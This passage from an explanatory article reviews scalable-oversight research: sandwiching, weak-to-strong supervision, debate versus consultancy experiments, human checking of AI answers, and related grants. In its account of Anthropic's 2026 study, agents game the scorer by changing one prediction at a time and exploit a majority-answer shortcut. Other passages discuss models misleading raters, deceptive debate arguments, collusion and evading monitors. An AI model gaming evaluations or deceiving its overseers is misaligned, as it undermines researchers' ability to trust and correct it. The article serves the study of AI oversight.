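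Cotra later wrote a post on how training could end in an AI takeover, which deliberately assumed naive safety methods. When a reader wondered whether this meant she had changed her mind about sandwiching, she replied that she was still fairly optimistic about it. She thought that careful versions of debate, amplification and similar methods could make a significant difference, and that researchers could test them through something like sandwiching. The evidence so far comes from research settings. As of October 2026, there was no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

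### Replacing the people with models

Sandwiching experiments are slow, because researchers have to recruit people, pilot each procedure and pay for long sessions. In July 2022 Bowman suggested "artificial sandwiching", in which a weaker model takes the non-expert's place. For instance, a model that can read only a short passage might question one that has read a whole book. Researchers could test a new procedure this way in hours instead of weeks.

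Bowman also saw limits to this method. If the two models differ only in ability, the weaker one should simply accept the stronger one's answer, which is not oversight. Researchers may have to create a conflict deliberately, for example by telling the stronger model to argue for a wrong answer. The method also gives no practice in working with people, and experiments with people remained Bowman's priority.

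Zhou and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.5 build websites from the requirements documents and score them. The share of requirements met was 0.656 with their method and 0.338 when the system had asked the user nothing. This shows that the finished sites reflected the extra information. However, the study relied mainly on simulated users, and a simulated user who already has a full list of requirements may answer more consistently than a person would.

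Sandwiching is closely related to weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one (the student). Researchers measure the result by "performance gap recovered", which EleutherAI gives as (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak). This has the same form as the share of the gap closed, with the weak model in place of the unaided person. The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, which is closer to Cotra's original standard than an expert's own exam score is.

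In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported using AI agents to look for better ways of doing this. The task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, with a small Qwen model teaching a larger one. Two human researchers spent seven days adapting existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. Their best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding. But one of the leading methods produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model.

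The 97% is weaker evidence about oversight than it looks. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the correct answers guided the whole search. In sandwiching, this would be like letting the non-experts consult the experts throughout. Some agents worked out individual answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the score changed, though Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected. The results on mathematics and coding are closer to a first attempt at a new task, although the researchers allowed some tuning there.

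In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 correct alignment failures in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on alignment tests, compared with 72% for the released model. This suggests that a weaker model can help align a stronger one at production scale. But the score came from existing tests, so the experiment did not show whether the weaker model could have judged the stronger one's behaviour without them.

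### When no expert outranks the model

Sandwiching requires someone who can judge the task better than the model can. An appendix to Cotra's post discusses what to do once nobody can. It starts from the assumption that a technique that has worked in several subjects, for people at several levels of ability, will probably keep working when the model moves from slightly below the best experts to slightly above them. This is plausible for a small improvement in the model, but less convincing for a large one or for a model that misleads people only once it can do so undetected.

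Assisted people may also do no better than the model alone. Jain and colleagues cite a review which found that people have more difficulty improving on an AI's judgements when the AI alone already outperforms them. A test with such a model therefore has to compare assisted people with both the model alone and unaided people.

Cotra suggested testing supervision by giving help to both experts and non-experts. For a model that picks stocks better than any analyst, a group of top hedge fund analysts and a group of ordinary people would each train a version, using the best assistance available. If the assistance supplies what the raters lack, their own expertise should hardly matter and the two versions should behave alike. That result would be encouraging, but both groups could miss the same problems, especially if they used the same helper models.

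Experts can also pool partial knowledge. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) covers tasks that no single specialist can fully judge, but where each can rule out some wrong answers. Suppose every question has four options and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A model that is wrong 30% of the time will pick the ruled-out option 10% of the time. Researchers can therefore estimate the error rate by multiplying the rate of ruled-out picks by three, even if no one knows the right answers. But the estimate will be too low if specialists mostly rule out obvious mistakes, which a strong model seldom makes.

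Measured outcomes, which Cotra also accepted as a research check, can mislead. In the mathematics task of Anthropic's April 2026 study, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. It told the strong model to pick that answer every time and ignored the weak teacher. Methods that exploited patterns like this also scored well on test problems from a different source, so the researchers could not have detected the problem from the scores alone. They identified the trick because they understood the method, and they reported that understanding the agents' ideas took far less time than coming up with them would have. They expected the ideas to become harder to understand if developers rewarded agents only for results.

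Cotra's remaining idea, which she called more speculative, was to look inside the model for signs that it was performing as well as it could. Researchers could practise on AlphaGo Zero by building tools that let professional Go players learn something new about the game from the system's internal workings. If the players improved, analysts could later use similar tools on the stock-picking model.

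## The grants and what the funded researchers found

Open Philanthropy made its awards in April 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) names seven recipients in Cotra's area:

- Cornell University: Yoav Artzi
- Georgia Institute of Technology: Faramarz Fekri
- New York University (NYU): Samuel Bowman
- University of Chicago: Victor Veitch
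- University of Massachusetts, Amherst: Mohit Iyyer
- University of Texas at Austin: Greg Durrett
- No institution given: Gabriel Recchia

By March 2024, Open Philanthropy had taken Recchia off the list and added Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois. The total for all areas of the request was $14.5 million in 2022 and $15.7 million by March 2024. It had reached $16.6 million by May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022). The page doesn't break this total down by area. If the seven original awards stayed within the request's limit of $1 million each, they totaled at most $7 million.

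Some related awards have their own pages. Open Philanthropy granted $408,255 over two years to Modulo Research for work led by Recchia on sandwiching experiments, datasets and tests of what language models can do. Two contracts with the company Surge AI, worth $126,250, paid for data for Recchia's experiments and model tests. Open Philanthropy also gave $40,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for a project led by Bowman to build a dataset for alignment research. It is unclear whether the 2022 list includes any of these awards.

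Bowman's and Recchia's groups published experiments on how well people can judge a source that knows more than they do but may be wrong. Both groups thanked Open Philanthropy for funding but did not name a particular grant.

### Debate and consultancy

In May 2022, Bowman was recruiting for a new alignment group at NYU. According to Bowman's *NYU is hiring alignment-interested researchers!* (2022), Open Philanthropy provided the group's initial funding for a starting project inspired by debate.

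Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a person who knows less than either decides which is right. In a debate over the median function, one model would argue that the function works, and the other could point to the list of four salaries to show that it doesn't. If developers train models to win such debates, a model that makes false claims should lose to an opponent that exposes them. This assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

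That may not always be so. In earlier experiments at OpenAI, people debated tricky physics questions, and dishonest debaters found they could build long arguments out of many small steps. Both sides knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither could confidently say which step contained the mistake. A judge would have trouble telling such an argument from a long one that was sound.

In consultancy, the comparison condition, the judge questions a single expert who argues for one answer. That answer has a 50% chance of being wrong, so a judge who always believes the expert will be right half the time. A non-programmer would hear only the case for the median function and would have to think to ask about lists of even length. The NYU researchers meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which raters deal with one model and cannot tell when it is misleading them.

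### The NYU experiments

The group's first two studies found no benefit from debate. Both used questions from QuALITY, the collection of long stories that Bowman also used in the first sandwiching experiment. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to each question and to pick out supporting quotations. Online workers then had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose between the answers. They did best when they saw the quotations without the arguments. The paper's acknowledgements list other funders but not Open Philanthropy.

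The two arguments in that study did not respond to each other, which might have explained the result. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also used 16 judges who had done well in a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. The judges chose the right answer 72.8% of the time after the first arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. With only the story and the quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time. The differences were not statistically significant.

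The third study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), had a different result. Its 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from NYU's debate team. The debaters had read the story, but the judge could see only what they wrote and the short passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, asked any questions, and either continued or ended the debate.

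Judges tried to maximise a score of log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability they finally assigned to the right answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. One who continues twice and ends 90% sure of the right answer scores −0.15 − 0.10 = −0.25. One who ends 99% sure of the wrong answer loses more than 6 points. The score therefore rewards judges for admitting doubt and keeping the debate short.

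| | Sessions | Judge was right | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human experts, judges were right ten percentage points more often in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04). Debate was also quicker, and the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. In 52% of the mistaken consultancy judgements, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. An opponent would have had a reason to supply that evidence.

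With GPT-4, the difference between debate and consultancy was not significant. One reason is that GPT-4 was worse than humans at arguing for the wrong answer. As a consultant, it fooled the judge 13% of the time when it did so, compared with 40% for human consultants. GPT-4 was also a poor debater. About 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters.

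Michael and colleagues took this as a sign that debate will become more useful as models get better at arguing, and consultancy more dangerous. The reasoning is plausible, but the trend is based on one model and one group of people, and neither GPT-4 condition differed significantly from either human one. The researchers added consultancy in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates, so the participants and their experience differed between conditions. The human result remained significant after adjusting for differences between judges, but only just (p = 0.049).

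Michael and colleagues suggested three reasons why they had found a benefit when the 2022 studies had not. Their debates had no fixed length, so a debater who lied always risked another reply. Their judges could ask questions. And the judges could not look at the story, whereas those in 2022 could skim it and may have paid less attention to the arguments.

The studies also made different comparisons. In 2022, the researchers compared people who read arguments with people who did not. In 2023, they compared two opposing experts with a single expert who was wrong half the time. Debate could work better than the single expert and still be no better than giving the judge five minutes with the story. The 2023 result matters most when the judge does not have that option, such as when a model draws on far more material than anyone could read.

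### Debate between models, with a model as judge

Consultancy may also be too weak a baseline, because the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time. An ordinary AI assistant gives its best answer, which is usually right more than half the time. In "open consultancy", the model chooses which answer to defend, and the judge can do fairly well by agreeing with it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), supported by Coefficient Giving, compared debate with this harder baseline. AI models took every role. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution. In the debates, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Unlike the judges in the 2023 study, this judge could see the whole problem and solution.

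To avoid rewarding a judge for approving everything, the researchers used macro-F1, which averages the judge's F1 scores on correct and incorrect solutions. For each kind of solution, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right, and R is the share of solutions of that kind that it identifies. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves them all, its accuracy is 75%. Its F1 is 0.86 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.43.

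Debate raised macro-F1 significantly for three of the five pairs of models. The gain was 14.0 percentage points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 15.7 when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. For a pair of Qwen models, it was 14.0 with the main judge instructions but 7.3 with simpler ones. In all three pairs, the judge approved fewer wrong solutions.

Debate made no significant difference for the other two pairs, in which the critics were no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked solutions themselves less often. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict in consultancy, it had checked the solution in 67–82% of the cases reviewed. With a critic present, this fell to 16–31%, and the judge mostly summarised what the two sides had said. Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge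 and the judge tests the critic's claims. But both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the study cannot show whether either would be enough alone.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference, and in the three successful pairs the judge gave the same verdict with or without them 94–99% of the time. A single criticism, as in Cotra's helper models, would have worked as well and used less computation. This suggests that the 2023 debates succeeded less because of their length than because the judge could not see the story. The comparison is rough, though, because the tasks and judges were different, and nobody had told the models in the 2026 study to defend a wrong answer. Elasky and colleagues also did not train a model on the judges' verdicts.

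### Checking an AI that is usually right

Recchia's group tested open consultancy on people. *Confirmation bias* reports two studies with questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that few people know. Each question had two possible answers. The AI gave the right one 75% of the time, and participants knew it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time".

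In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, then discussed them with one of OpenAI's GPT models and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, a statistically significant shortfall from the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the model's direct answer. Half of the participants had first read arguments by the model for both answers, much like a one-round debate. This group reached 73% and the other 69%, but its improvement from first answer to last was not significantly larger. The arguments did seem to help when the model's own answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

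Some participants succeeded by finding contradictions in the model's statements. In 72 conversations, the participant reached the right answer although the model had been wrong when asked directly. In 40 of them, the participant had drawn out contradictory statements, combined information from several questions, or both. In another 20, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. Looking for contradictions would not work against a model that was consistently wrong or careful in its deception.

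The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each one, they read an answer written by GPT-4, researched it online for about 20 minutes, and recorded their confidence before and after. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This was a version of Cotra's helper model, but it didn't improve accuracy. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead to useful research.

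After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This was also true of a later group who earned $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone who confirms one true statement in a wrong answer may come to trust the whole answer. But the questions GPT-4 got wrong may also be those on which a web search is most misleading, and people who had never seen its answer might have moved toward the same wrong answer.

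Ten other people did the research with no AI help and were right 73% of the time, about the same as both main groups. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and another two scored only 50% and 58%. With so few people, this is weak evidence that seeing the AI's answers made the best researchers less accurate. Recchia's group also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 72 records of how the top two performers had researched questions, then had it write similar research notes for new questions. Writing the notes did not make its answers more accurate than when it was asked directly.

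These results led Recchia and colleagues to re-examine the data from the first sandwiching experiment, in which people using a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and unaided people. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. That would raise the combined score without anyone detecting the chatbot's errors, and the gain would disappear once the chatbot could answer every question the person could. Longer conversations may also have been about harder questions, so the lower accuracy does not prove that questioning the chatbot was useless.

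Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy. In the 2026 debate study, debate beat open consultancy for three pairs of models, but the judges were not human.

### Later funding

Open Philanthropy later made three grants of $100,000 each to support theoretical and experimental work on scalable oversight by Dimitris Papailiopoulos at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Jason Lee at Princeton University and Samet Oymak at the University of Michigan.

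Open Philanthropy later issued a much larger call for technical AI safety research, *Request for Proposals* (2025), which listed 21 research areas. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Helping people give better feedback was no longer an area of its own, but two areas continued parts of that work. In "reward hacking of human oversight", applicants could study when models trick raters into giving them scores they don't deserve, and how serious the problem is. "Control evaluations" covered tests of whether misaligned models could get around the systems that constrain and monitor them, and Open Philanthropy especially wanted such tests for oversight methods like debate.

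Cotra had mainly asked for methods that would make raters more accurate, while these two areas are mostly about how oversight fails. Open Philanthropy marked control evaluations, but not reward hacking of human oversight, as one of its favourite topics. It also warned that oversight methods might stop working if models learned to collude undetected or to tell a test from a real opportunity to misbehave.
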